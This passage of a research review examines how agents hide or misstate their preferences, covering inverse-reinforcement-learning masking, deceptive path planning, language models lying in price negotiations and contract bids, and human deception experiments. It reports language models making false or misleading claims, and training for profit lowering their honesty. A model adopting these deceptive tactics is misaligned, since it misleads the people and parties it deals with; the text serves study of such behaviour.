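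Because ψ is the smallest gap, the agent can meet the target by changing its behaviour in a few rounds, and the other pairs of rounds may remain as informative as before. The problem of hiding a utility function is stricter in this respect, since its formula requires every gap to shrink below the target.

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated a radar that faced a different pattern of interference in each of 100 rounds. The radar chose signals with six components to maximise the ratio of signal to interference and noise within a power budget. As the researchers raised η from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, the radar had to depart further from its budget. They conclude that a small departure causes the observer a large loss, but they measure that loss by η, which they set themselves. They do not compare the budget the observer would reconstruct with the true one.

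They also consider an agent with only a noisy estimate of the utility function the observer has set. The probability that the agent misses its target margin is at most Φ(c)^K, where K is the number of rounds and Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below c. If c were 1, this bound would be 18% after 10 rounds and about 3 in 100 million after 100.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because c also depends on the rounds. It rises when two rounds closely resemble each other, which becomes more likely as the interaction gets longer. It also rises as the noise shrinks, so the limit approaches 100% for an agent with a nearly perfect estimate, even though such an agent should find its target easiest to meet.

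### Hiding a destination

In Masters and Sardiña's work on deceptive path planning, an observer watches a single journey and considers a short list of possible destinations. The observer judges a destination more likely when the route so far would be less of a detour on the way there. Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the true destination is the observer's leading guess. Within a certain distance of the destination, further deception isn't worthwhile and the agent should go straight there.

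Suppose a van starts 10 km from each of two depots, which are 6 km apart. It can drive to the point midway between them, staying equally far from both, and then turn towards its destination. An observer can't tell which depot it is heading for until the last 3 km. The trip is 12.5 km long instead of 10, so hiding the destination for three quarters of the journey makes it 25% longer.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to agents that learn by trial and error and have no map to plan with. The agent first learns the value of each action under its real reward function and under several false ones. It can use these values to hide its destination in two ways.

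The ambiguity method picks actions that leave the observer as uncertain as possible while still progressing towards the real goal. It drops a false goal from the calculation once the route has made that goal implausible. Without this step, the agent zigzagged as it tried to keep every destination plausible. The irrationality method scores each action by combining its real value with a measure of how little sense the route makes for any of the goals. An agent that puts more weight on irrationality wanders more.

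Liu and colleagues compared these agents with an honest one on 40 maps with three or five possible destinations, and on 10 maps from the game Pac-Man. An algorithm that did not account for deception estimated the probability of each goal as the agent moved. The score was the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the true goal, so a positive score means that the algorithm rated a false goal as more likely than the true one.

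| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Mild irrationality | −0.13 |
| Strong irrationality | −0.009 |

All three deceptive agents scored significantly higher than the honest agent, but even the best only brought the observer close to a tie. The most irrational agent sometimes took a route more than four times as long as the honest agent's. The ambiguity agent took shorter routes than either irrational agent.

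The reward an agent loses by taking a longer route depends on how heavily it discounts later rewards. Reaching the goal earned 10,000, and each ordinary step subtracted 1. Without discounting, an agent that took 200 steps instead of 50 would lose only 150, or 1.5% of its reward. If each step reduced the value of later rewards by 1%, it would lose nearly four fifths.

The researchers also showed the routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants' guesses were close to chance even for the honest agent, and on average they favoured a false goal. The deceptive agents were still misleading people after three quarters of the route, when the algorithm had usually identified the true goal.

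Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning made people suspicious of honest routes. People are also worse than an algorithm at judging which route is shortest, which could explain the result too. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why random behaviour still reveals preferences

An observer who sees many trips can still learn an agent's reward function even if the agent hides its destination on one trip. An older method for hiding the reward function makes the agent behave as randomly as possible while still earning some minimum reward. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proved in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that a standard IRL method can still recover the agent's ranking of all possible policies from this behavior.

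This happens because the most random policy that earns a given reward is a softmax policy with a lower β. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the agent picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 0.1, it picks them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, and its average reward falls from 1.58 to 1.07. The order is unchanged, so an observer with enough data can still infer the ranking. The observer might need over 2,000 choices to separate the top two options here. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, however, an observer given 10 complete runs learned to perform almost as well as the best possible agent.

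Their alternative, Max Misinformation, gives the agent an "anti-reward" for behaviour that its real reward would discourage. The agent maximises the anti-reward while keeping its real reward above a chosen minimum. If the anti-reward favours the worst of the three options, the agent can earn the same 1.07 by picking the best option 53% of the time and the worst 47%, and never picking the middle one. A naive observer would conclude that the worst option is nearly as good as the best and that the middle one is worthless.

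How well the agent hides its reward function depends heavily on the choice of anti-reward. Chirra and colleagues measured the correlation between the real reward function and the one the observer recovered, so a lower number means better concealment. In a grid world with four rooms, the correlation was 0.03 with the better anti-reward, 0.09 with a method that adds noise while the agent learns, and 0.22 with the other anti-reward. On randomly generated problems, the better anti-reward and the noise method did almost equally well, at 0.30 and 0.31.

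*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) also aims to give false beliefs to an observer who uses IRL. One of its three kinds of deception, called equivocal, leaves the observer unsure which of two possible objectives the agent has.

### When the observer knows the method

Most of these algorithms assume a naive observer. The radar work explicitly assumes that the observer does not know about the masking. It leaves the game in which the observer does know, which is the kind equilibrium theory covers, to future research.

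The shopper example suggests how much the secrecy matters. An observer who knows that the shopper treats the two goods alike and has halved the margin can recover the original bundles exactly. Each masked bundle would have been 1 over budget in the other week, so the observer doubles this to get the original margin of 2 and works out the bundles from that. Complete masking is safer. Every shopper who treats the goods alike and has diminishing returns from each would then buy 1.33 of each good, so even an observer who knows the method can't tell these shoppers apart.

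Chirra and colleagues tested observers who knew the agent was visiting bad states on purpose. These observers sorted the visited states into clusters, guessed which cluster reflected the agent's real preferences, and ran IRL on that cluster alone. They did worse than an observer who took all the behaviour at face value.

This result favours the agent, but the observers knew only that the agent was being deceptive and did not work backwards from its algorithm. In the example with three options, an observer that knew the algorithm would know that the agent mixes the best option with the worst. If it also knew that the agent insists on more than half the maximum reward, it could infer that the option chosen 53% of the time is the best.

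### Where the motive comes from

Like Cao and colleagues' path planner, these agents mislead because their designers built them to. If the designers set η or the weight on irrationality to zero, the agent behaves honestly. The experiments therefore show that agents can hide their preferences from particular inference methods, sometimes with little sacrifice, but not that an agent would do so without being designed to.

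The radar's objective includes the performance it loses by masking its utility, but not the jamming it avoids, so an engineer has to decide how much masking is worthwhile. To find out whether a radar would learn to mask its utility on its own, researchers would have to reward it only for tracking targets and let the observer's jamming affect how well it tracks.

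## Agents trained or prompted to bargain

The masking radar hides its utility because its designers included a term for doing so in its objective. Most of the bargaining agents in this section have the simpler goal of getting a good deal. Some learned to negotiate through practice, while others are language models given a role, a price limit and instructions to haggle. If they misstate what they want, we need to know how much of that came from the agents and how much from the researchers' task setup.

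### Feigned interest in a worthless item

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. Each side had its own private values for the items, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each side. No item was worthless to both sides, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between paid workers. This taught them fluent English, but they gave in too easily. The researchers then tried two improvements. In the first, a network practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model and learned from its own scores. In the second, a network planned ahead by drafting 10 messages, simulating the rest of the conversation five times after each, and sending the message with the best average result.

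The table gives the negotiator's average score first and its partner's second.

| Negotiator | Against the imitation model | Against people | Agreement rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The improved negotiators gained much less against people, who often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

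Lewis and colleagues also found "numerous cases" in which a model showed interest in an item it didn't value and later gave it up as if compromising. In their example, the items are four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats are worth anything to the model. It first offers the ball in return for everything else. When the person refuses, it says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. The person accepts, and the model scores the full 10 points.

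The model's opening offer was not a false statement, and the model would have scored 10 under that deal too. The offer misleads only a partner who assumes, as ordinary IRL does, that people ask only for things they want. The person makes the only plainly false claim in the exchange, saying the ball would give them nothing when it is worth 2 points to them.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive by pursuing their goals. They note that the workers were generally honest, so imitation alone would have made deceptive messages unlikely. But they don't count the cases they describe, so we cannot tell whether practice and planning made the tactic more common. A negotiator that always starts by asking for nearly everything, without modeling its partner's beliefs, would also produce the exchange about the books.

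A tactic learned against a fixed partner may also fail against others. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) revisited the same task with modern language models. A small model trained against one unchanging partner reached agreement with that partner 86.5% of the time. It reached agreement only 52.3% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model it had not encountered in training, and 17.9% of the time with a copy of itself. When the researchers trained both sides together, one of the two resulting small models reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro 72.3% of the time.

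### Rewards for hiding a role

Other researchers have deliberately given agents a motive to mislead. Strouse and colleagues did this in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) by adding a term to the training objective that penalises competing agents for revealing their goals. The penalty encourages agents to hide their goals, but not to induce any particular false belief.

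Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser reward misdirection more directly in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. Their game has three teams. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green lumberjack harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The researchers gave red a bonus for each action, based on how it would change another player's belief about red's role:

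bonus = −log [P(action | true role) / P(action | observer's current belief)]

The denominator is the action's probability averaged over the roles that the observer considers possible. Suppose that average is 0.2. If a red player would take the action with probability 0.5, the action is evidence that the agent is red, and the bonus is −0.92. If a red player would take it with probability 0.1, the action is evidence that the agent is not red, and the bonus is +0.69. Because the bonus is part of the reward, the agent can plan for deception later in the game, which Aitchison and colleagues see as an advantage over Strouse and colleagues' method.

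With the bonus, red misled the blue team. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.62 to the other players' true roles, compared with 0.71 when red had no bonus. A blue player who knew only the size of each team would have assigned 0.66, so blue players ended up worse informed than if they had ignored the game. Red's average score rose only from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where −10 means that blue rescued the general.

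Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The researchers suggest that deception may have been less useful to red than they expected, or too hard to learn. But green became increasingly deceptive even though it never received a bonus. The researchers suspect that red was posing as green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue. If so, green's deception was an indirect result of rewarding red for deception.

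### Haggling over groceries

Language models can bargain without special training. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models buy and sell cheap groceries such as rice, soap and bananas, with the same model playing both sides. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so the two could always agree on a price that benefited both.

A negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never reached a deal, both got nothing.

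The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's limit: both, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations under each condition, or 320 in total.

GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the agents were about their own limits. A score of 0 means an outright lie, 1 means misleading claims that are not technically false, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. Scores of 3 and 4 go to agents that are open about their limits or help the other side at their own expense. The table covers the two conditions in which only one side knew both limits. Gains are shares of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits.

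| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Gain of uninformed buyer | Honesty of informed buyer | Gain of uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70% | 1.02 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69% | 1.01 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66% | 1.16 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59% | 1.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58% | 1.23 | 64% |

A typical informed agent therefore made misleading claims but did not lie outright, though some agents did. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time. It later said that it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price.

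Buyers were less honest when they knew the seller's limit. Their honesty scores ranged from 1.45 to 1.81 when neither side knew the other's limit, and from 1.01 to 1.26 when only the buyer knew the seller's. Sellers' scores were low in both cases.

Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus, but for every model the uninformed side got more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agent moved towards an extreme opening price set by the other side. (One passage in their paper says instead that trusting, uninformed agents made the concessions, but the results show the opposite.)

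The same pattern would arise under a simple rule in which each side opens with the best price that the other might accept, and they then meet halfway. For rice, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. If the seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, a seller who knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55, while a buyer who knows only the seller's range opens at $1.20. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the uninformed buyer 75% of the surplus. If both know the other's limit, or neither does, they meet at $2.10 and split the surplus evenly. The models' results were also mostly close to even in those two conditions. The largest gap was for Qwen3.5-9B, where sellers got 60% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit.

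Under this rule, what the agents say about their limits makes no difference. The informed agent loses because it opens with a realistic offer, and its misleading messages do not make up for that.

The experiment cannot show whether lying benefits an agent in general. Each model played against itself, so its average gain across both roles had to be about half the surplus, no matter how honest it was.

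### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from its deals. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty or deception. They used two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update. In the first experiments, they trained one side against a fixed partner that did not know its limit. The table shows the changes in that situation, with prices and gains as shares of the surplus.

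| Trained side | Method | Change in price | Change in its own gain | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller raised prices most but gained least, because it closed 28 percentage points fewer deals. Its average sale price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers would have been better off refusing.

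In another experiment, one model learned both roles by negotiating with itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour instead of settling on an even split, and the agents closed fewer deals, which lowered the total gain. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 when the model was trained with GRPO and by 0.43 with CISPO.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception emerged from the pursuit of profit alone. The fall in honesty scores supports this, but the scores may partly reflect tougher offers. In one example, the seller's opening message about salt was equally bland before and after training, but its asking price rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge's rating of the seller's honesty for the whole negotiation fell from 2 to 0. The researchers themselves say that the offers changed rather than the language.

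The size of the effect also depends on whether training uses ranks or profits. The researchers trained on how each attempt ranked among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. When they used the profits themselves, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell only half as much, while the GRPO buyer's fell by 0.30 instead of 0.35.

### Does lying earn a larger share?

To find out whether less honest models do better, researchers have to make different models negotiate with each other. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *PieArena* with 13 models and scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Some scenarios involved a single price, while others involved several terms, such as salary and start date. Language models that were not told which models had produced the transcripts checked them for lies.

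The share of lies was about 11% for Grok-4, 16% for Grok-3, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gains, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the difference in lying.

That is a small advantage, and lying may not have caused it. A model that bargains harder over price might also make more false claims, but earn more because of its offers. Grok-4 achieved competitive results despite its low lie rate. Zhu and colleagues also rated how each negotiator's conduct would affect its reputation, and models with better ratings than their opponents tended to earn less. But the negotiations were separate, so a bad reputation could not affect a model's later deals.

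Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6% when several terms were negotiable to 47% in negotiations over price alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss relies on claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline.

### Bidders who cannot meet the terms

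*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models lied in most negotiations even when nobody had given them permission to. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents with private information about skills, costs and delivery times competed for a contract. GPT-4o played a client who chose between them using only their statements, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared each statement with the facts.

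In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both terms, so an honest bidder has to admit a serious shortcoming.

When the instructions did not mention deception, the first bidder made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-proposal contests, depending on the model. Explicitly allowing deception raised the range to 90% to 98%. Permission therefore made little difference to whether the first bidder lied at all, partly because it already lied in most contests without permission.

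In another experiment, the agents reviewed their results and rewrote their own instructions before bidding again, with no guidance except to improve their strategy. Among bidders whose instructions did not mention deception, the share of messages with a false claim rose for all six models, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok-4. These bidders were already making false claims, so it is more accurate to say that self-improvement made deception more frequent than to say, as Ying and colleagues do, that deception emerged through it.

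They also report that the agents won far more contracts after revising their instructions, with GPT-5's win rate rising from 6% to 48%. But the starting rates are hard to interpret. The client had to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, yet in the single-proposal contests they add up to no more than 16% for any model. We therefore can't tell how much the revisions helped, or whether the extra lies were responsible.

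In a smaller set of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest even after the researchers told it to compete without lying. But agents given this advice still made false claims in about 40% of their messages.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The simulated fruit buyer misled the seller because it had an accurate model of the seller and searched for the action that benefited it most. A language model can have an accurate model of the other side without doing this search. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale. The copies had to agree on 10 terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers sometimes gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other cared about.

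In the experiment, giving only the seller this list raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's own average went from 0.45 to 0.40, a small fall compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The information clearly didn't give the seller an advantage, although a seller who has it should be able to give up something the buyer wants and ask for a higher price in return. Informing only the buyer hardly changed either score.

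By the middle of a negotiation, the informed buyers could identify the seller's most important preferences in their written reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. Even agents without the list did better than chance by inferring preferences from the conversation. But when the agents offered the other side something it wanted, they usually didn't ask for anything valuable in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

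The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. This fits the grocery negotiations, where opening offers seemed to matter more than private information.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to help the agents by making each one state what it would give and ask for before every offer. This did not make the agreements more efficient, and informed agents failed to reach agreement in 20% of negotiations instead of 13%. The researchers suggest having agents search explicitly over sequences of offers. Lewis and colleagues' planner similarly simulated conversations to the end, which raised their negotiator's score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.3.

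This experiment suggests why models may gain so little from lying, although it did not test lying. To manipulate an observer well, an agent has to work out how a false belief will change the observer's later offers, then choose its own offers to exploit that change. A model can make a misleading claim about its costs without doing either.

### How unprompted is the lying?

The researchers did not tell any of the grocery sellers to lie, and the sellers' rewards and goals did not mention deception, so in that sense their misleading claims were unprompted. But several things the researchers supplied made such claims more likely.

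Every agent in the grocery negotiations had a persona, such as a budget-conscious shopper or a market vendor who wants a modest profit. The researchers also told an informed agent that its opponent did not know its limit, and gave it the range the opponent had in mind for that limit, which is much like giving the fruit buyer a model of the seller's beliefs. Each agent had to write down a bargaining strategy that its opponent would not see.

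Ying and colleagues' default instructions to bidders were more leading. They told each bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client that it was the best choice for the stated requirements. A bidder that could not meet those requirements could hardly follow the instructions honestly. The high rate of false claims is still a safety concern, since businesses give similar instructions, but it does not show that the models would lie without such pressure.

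Language models have also learned from much human writing about negotiation, where people routinely pretend they can't go any higher or lower. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own conduct in the setting that allowed deception, Kimi K2 called its misleading claims bluffing and said this was standard practice in competitive bargaining. The models may therefore be repeating a familiar way of haggling rather than working out for themselves that they would benefit from giving the other agent a false belief.

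Fine-tuning on profit provides better evidence that the goal itself encourages deception, because the honesty scores fell while the personas and instructions stayed the same. Human text may still have influenced the result, since the model had already learned to haggle. That influence can't explain Green's disguise in the game with the general, because those agents never learned from text, but this evidence comes from a single small game.

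Language models did most of the judging, which is a further problem with the measurements. GPT-5.2 rated the grocery negotiations and was also one of the five models negotiating. Ying and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human experts on 50 sessions and found good agreement about which messages contained false claims. Zhu and colleagues also compared their judges with human annotators. These checks make it more likely that the judges recognised false statements, but they do not show why a model made those statements.

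Because a false statement could be a mistake, Ying and colleagues looked for intent to deceive in the agents' own reflections. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns. The analysis used the setting in which the researchers had allowed deception, so it provides little evidence about the agents' intentions when nobody had mentioned deception.

### False statements and misleading actions

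An observer using IRL learns from an agent's actions, so the agent's lies affect what the observer infers only if the observer also treats statements as evidence. In the grocery negotiations, an agent could ignore everything the other side said and still infer that side's limit from the prices it offered. A seller could then mislead this agent by holding out for a high price, without saying anything false.

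Poker provides a clearer case of misleading actions, although the players hide their cards rather than their preferences. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three Claude agents play 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, each with 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Agents in all groups bluffed, but only those with notes did so because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did this in 18.2% of hands if they also had advice on poker strategy, and in 11.6% without it. One agent noted that an opponent tended to fold under pressure late in a hand, then raised three times with weak cards until the opponent folded.

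Lin and Hou conclude that memory allows agents to develop models of their opponents. But the difference between agents with and without memory may partly reflect how they measured those models. Coders looked for them in the agents' saved notes, so an agent that could not keep notes had less opportunity to show that it had one. The models were also not very accurate. Only 55% of the descriptions of opponents pointed in the right direction, not significantly better than chance.

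The agents were not instructed to deceive, but bluffing is a normal part of poker, and their training data surely covered it. Their adapting this familiar tactic to particular opponents is more informative, because it is closer to the fruit buyer's behaviour than a general habit of exaggerating would be.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in games where players announce an action and then privately choose what to do. In one game, a player announces how many fish it will take from a shared lake. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues count these departures as lying, but an agent can depart from its announcement without having tried to mislead anyone.

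But the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose what to promise. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably also break its own. However, a model might break a promise only because it was assigned. Most of the models usually showed no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, which suggests that many simply picked the action with the best payoff.

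## Human experiments and behaviour in real markets

People who use a music or video app can usually guess that it learns from what they do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this belief changes how they behave.

### A music player that learns

A naive listener's clicks depend only on the song that is playing, while a strategic listener's also depend on what they think the algorithm takes into account and whether they expect it to choose songs for them later. Cen and colleagues varied both beliefs while drawing everyone's songs at random from the same pool.

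The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a purpose-built player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping. The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

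Participants who were told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The average for those who were told neither was in between, about three songs away from each. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause, and they spent roughly a fifth less time on each song.

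People who hear that likes matter might click "like" more often simply because they think the researchers want them to. Cen and colleagues reply that some of the changes involved behaviour the instructions never mentioned. For example, participants who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, and those who expected recommendations used the other controls more. The researchers also point to changes in how much listening time varied between songs, but these were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

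If people click "like" to improve their own recommendations, hearing that likes matter should affect them more when they expect recommendations. The study found no strong evidence of this, a result that is harder to reconcile with planning. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to shape recommendations. But participants may have followed the hint without thinking about what they would gain, and those who expected recommendations may have found the task more interesting.

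The participants had no reason to mislead the player, since they and the algorithm both benefited from good recommendations. Most of what the experiment measured is therefore closer to teaching than to manipulation. But in a survey afterwards, some people described sending false signals. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to hear more punk. That false signal about one song gave the player a more accurate picture of the listener's taste. Others hid their taste by withholding likes from songs they enjoyed, because they feared getting too many similar ones. One YouTube user gave likes to videos they disliked and dislikes to videos they enjoyed, to stay unpredictable.

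The study reports that about 47% of participants clearly described such behaviour on their own apps, while 28% did not and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate runs, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also included examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

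### Holding back at work

In the ratchet effect, workers have a stronger reason to mislead, because a firm that learns how productive they are can raise their targets or cut their pay. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled this problem over several periods and tested the model in the laboratory. They observed substantial ratchet effects when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, as the model predicted.

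When employers compete for workers, a firm that raises a good worker's target too far may lose that worker to another employer, so the worker has less reason to hide how productive they can be. The result also makes it unlikely that people held back output merely because they disliked the effort, because they would then have held back under competition too.

### Building trust before a lie

During the Second World War, German intelligence gained control of a Soviet spy network and used it to send reports to Moscow. At first many of the reports were accurate, presumably so that Moscow would trust a false one when it mattered. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested this tactic with 417 people, mostly students in Paris.

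In each of 20 periods, a sender sees whether a number is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver then picks any point between 0 and 1. The receiver earns more the closer that point is to the number, while a human sender earns more the further away it is. Period 5 counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth. The receiver learns after each period whether the message was true, so a single lie reveals that the sender is human.

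In the main version, the researchers did not tell receivers what human senders wanted. They told receivers only that these senders lied half the time on average, and they made this true by giving each human sender a fixed stock of about ten true and ten false messages.

In 28% of games, human senders told the truth in the first four periods and then lied in the fifth. Coin tosses would have produced this pattern in 3% of games, and equilibrium play would produce it in 14%. The tactic also earned more than it would in equilibrium, where every strategy in use earns the same. Senders who used it earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 292.

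The tactic works on a receiver who assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie in every period, so that a human tells the truth four times in a row only one time in 16. After four true messages, this receiver lowers the estimated probability that the sender is human from 80% to 20% and sees only a 10% chance of a lie in period 5. In the experiment, receivers who had seen four true messages were lied to in period 5 about half the time.

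Of these receivers, 57% never became more cautious from one period to the next, even in period 5. Another 24% trusted the sender more as the true messages accumulated, but became more cautious in period 5. The cautious group's expected earnings over the first five periods were 695 points, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with a model in which a quarter of players are rational and the rest do not see that the other side's behaviour depends on what has happened so far. They chose a quarter to match the 28% of senders, so that match is not independent evidence for the model, but a quarter also fits the share of cautious receivers. The model also predicts that senders will use the tactic just as often if period 5 counts ten times as much, or if only one sender in ten is a computer. In equilibrium, the share would rise to 18% in the first case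 and fall to about 7.5% in the second. The observed share hardly changed in either case.

### People in a buyer and seller game

Alon and colleagues studied only simulated buyers and sellers, but *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes people playing a similar game. A computer tells the buyer the value of an object, from 1 to 10. The buyer suggests a price to the seller, who knows nothing else about the value and then sets the actual price. If that price is below the value, they trade, and the buyer keeps the difference. Otherwise both get nothing. The pair play 60 rounds, and neither learns during the game whether any trade went through.

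The researchers sorted 76 buyers into three groups by how the prices they suggested varied with the objects' values. One group suggested higher prices for more valuable objects, which gave the seller useful information. Another concealed the values by always suggesting low prices. The third misled the seller by suggesting high prices for low-value objects and low prices for valuable ones.

Suppose one object is worth 2 to the buyer and another 10, and the seller charges whatever the buyer suggests. An honest buyer who suggests half the value each time gains 1 on the first object and 5 on the second, for a total of 6. A misdirecting buyer suggests 5 for the first and 1 for the second. The first trade fails, but the buyer gains 9 on the second. The seller earns 6 from the honest buyer and only 1 from the misdirecting buyer. In both cases the seller sees one suggestion of 1 and one of 5, so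 they cannot tell the two buyers apart, whereas a buyer who always suggests 1 is much easier to recognise.

The buyer gives up less by misdirecting in this game than in the fruit game, where it has to eat a fruit it likes less. It loses very little by making a false suggestion about a cheap object, because it had little to gain from buying the object anyway.

*Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, which first reported the experiment, describes these types as levels of strategic deception, but they do not correspond neatly to levels of reasoning. An honest buyer may understand the seller but want to share the gains. A buyer who always suggests a low price may be deliberately hiding the values, or may just think buyers should ask for low prices. The researchers also fixed the number of groups at three before sorting the buyers, so the sorting does not show that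 people naturally fall into three types.

### Fitting a lie to the listener

A liar who thinks about the listener should choose a lie that the listener will find plausible. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested this with a marble game in which 212 students alternated between sending and receiving reports, playing against a computer that they believed was another person.

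The sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender gets a point for each red marble reported and the receiver gets one for each blue. If the receiver rejects a false report, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both players still get their points from the report, but the receiver loses 5. The researchers told players to win by as many points as possible.

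Given these payoffs, a receiver maximises their expected lead by rejecting a report of k red marbles when the probability that it is false is above 5/(5 + 2k). This threshold is 45% for a report of three and 26% for a report of seven. The probability depends on the mix of marbles in the box, which both players can see. If half the marbles are red, an honest sender will draw seven or more red marbles about 17% of the time. If only a fifth are red, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

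The senders lied less when the truth already favoured them. When they earned points for red, each extra red marble they drew reduced the odds of a lie by about 24%. They also adjusted the size of their lies to the mix of marbles in the box. If they had thought receivers rejected reports at random, they should always have told the biggest lie.

Senders could still make this adjustment without thinking about the receiver, by avoiding numbers they find implausible themselves. Oey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the audience's beliefs differed from the sender's. Senders fitted their lies to the audience's beliefs, which is stronger evidence that they were modelling another mind.

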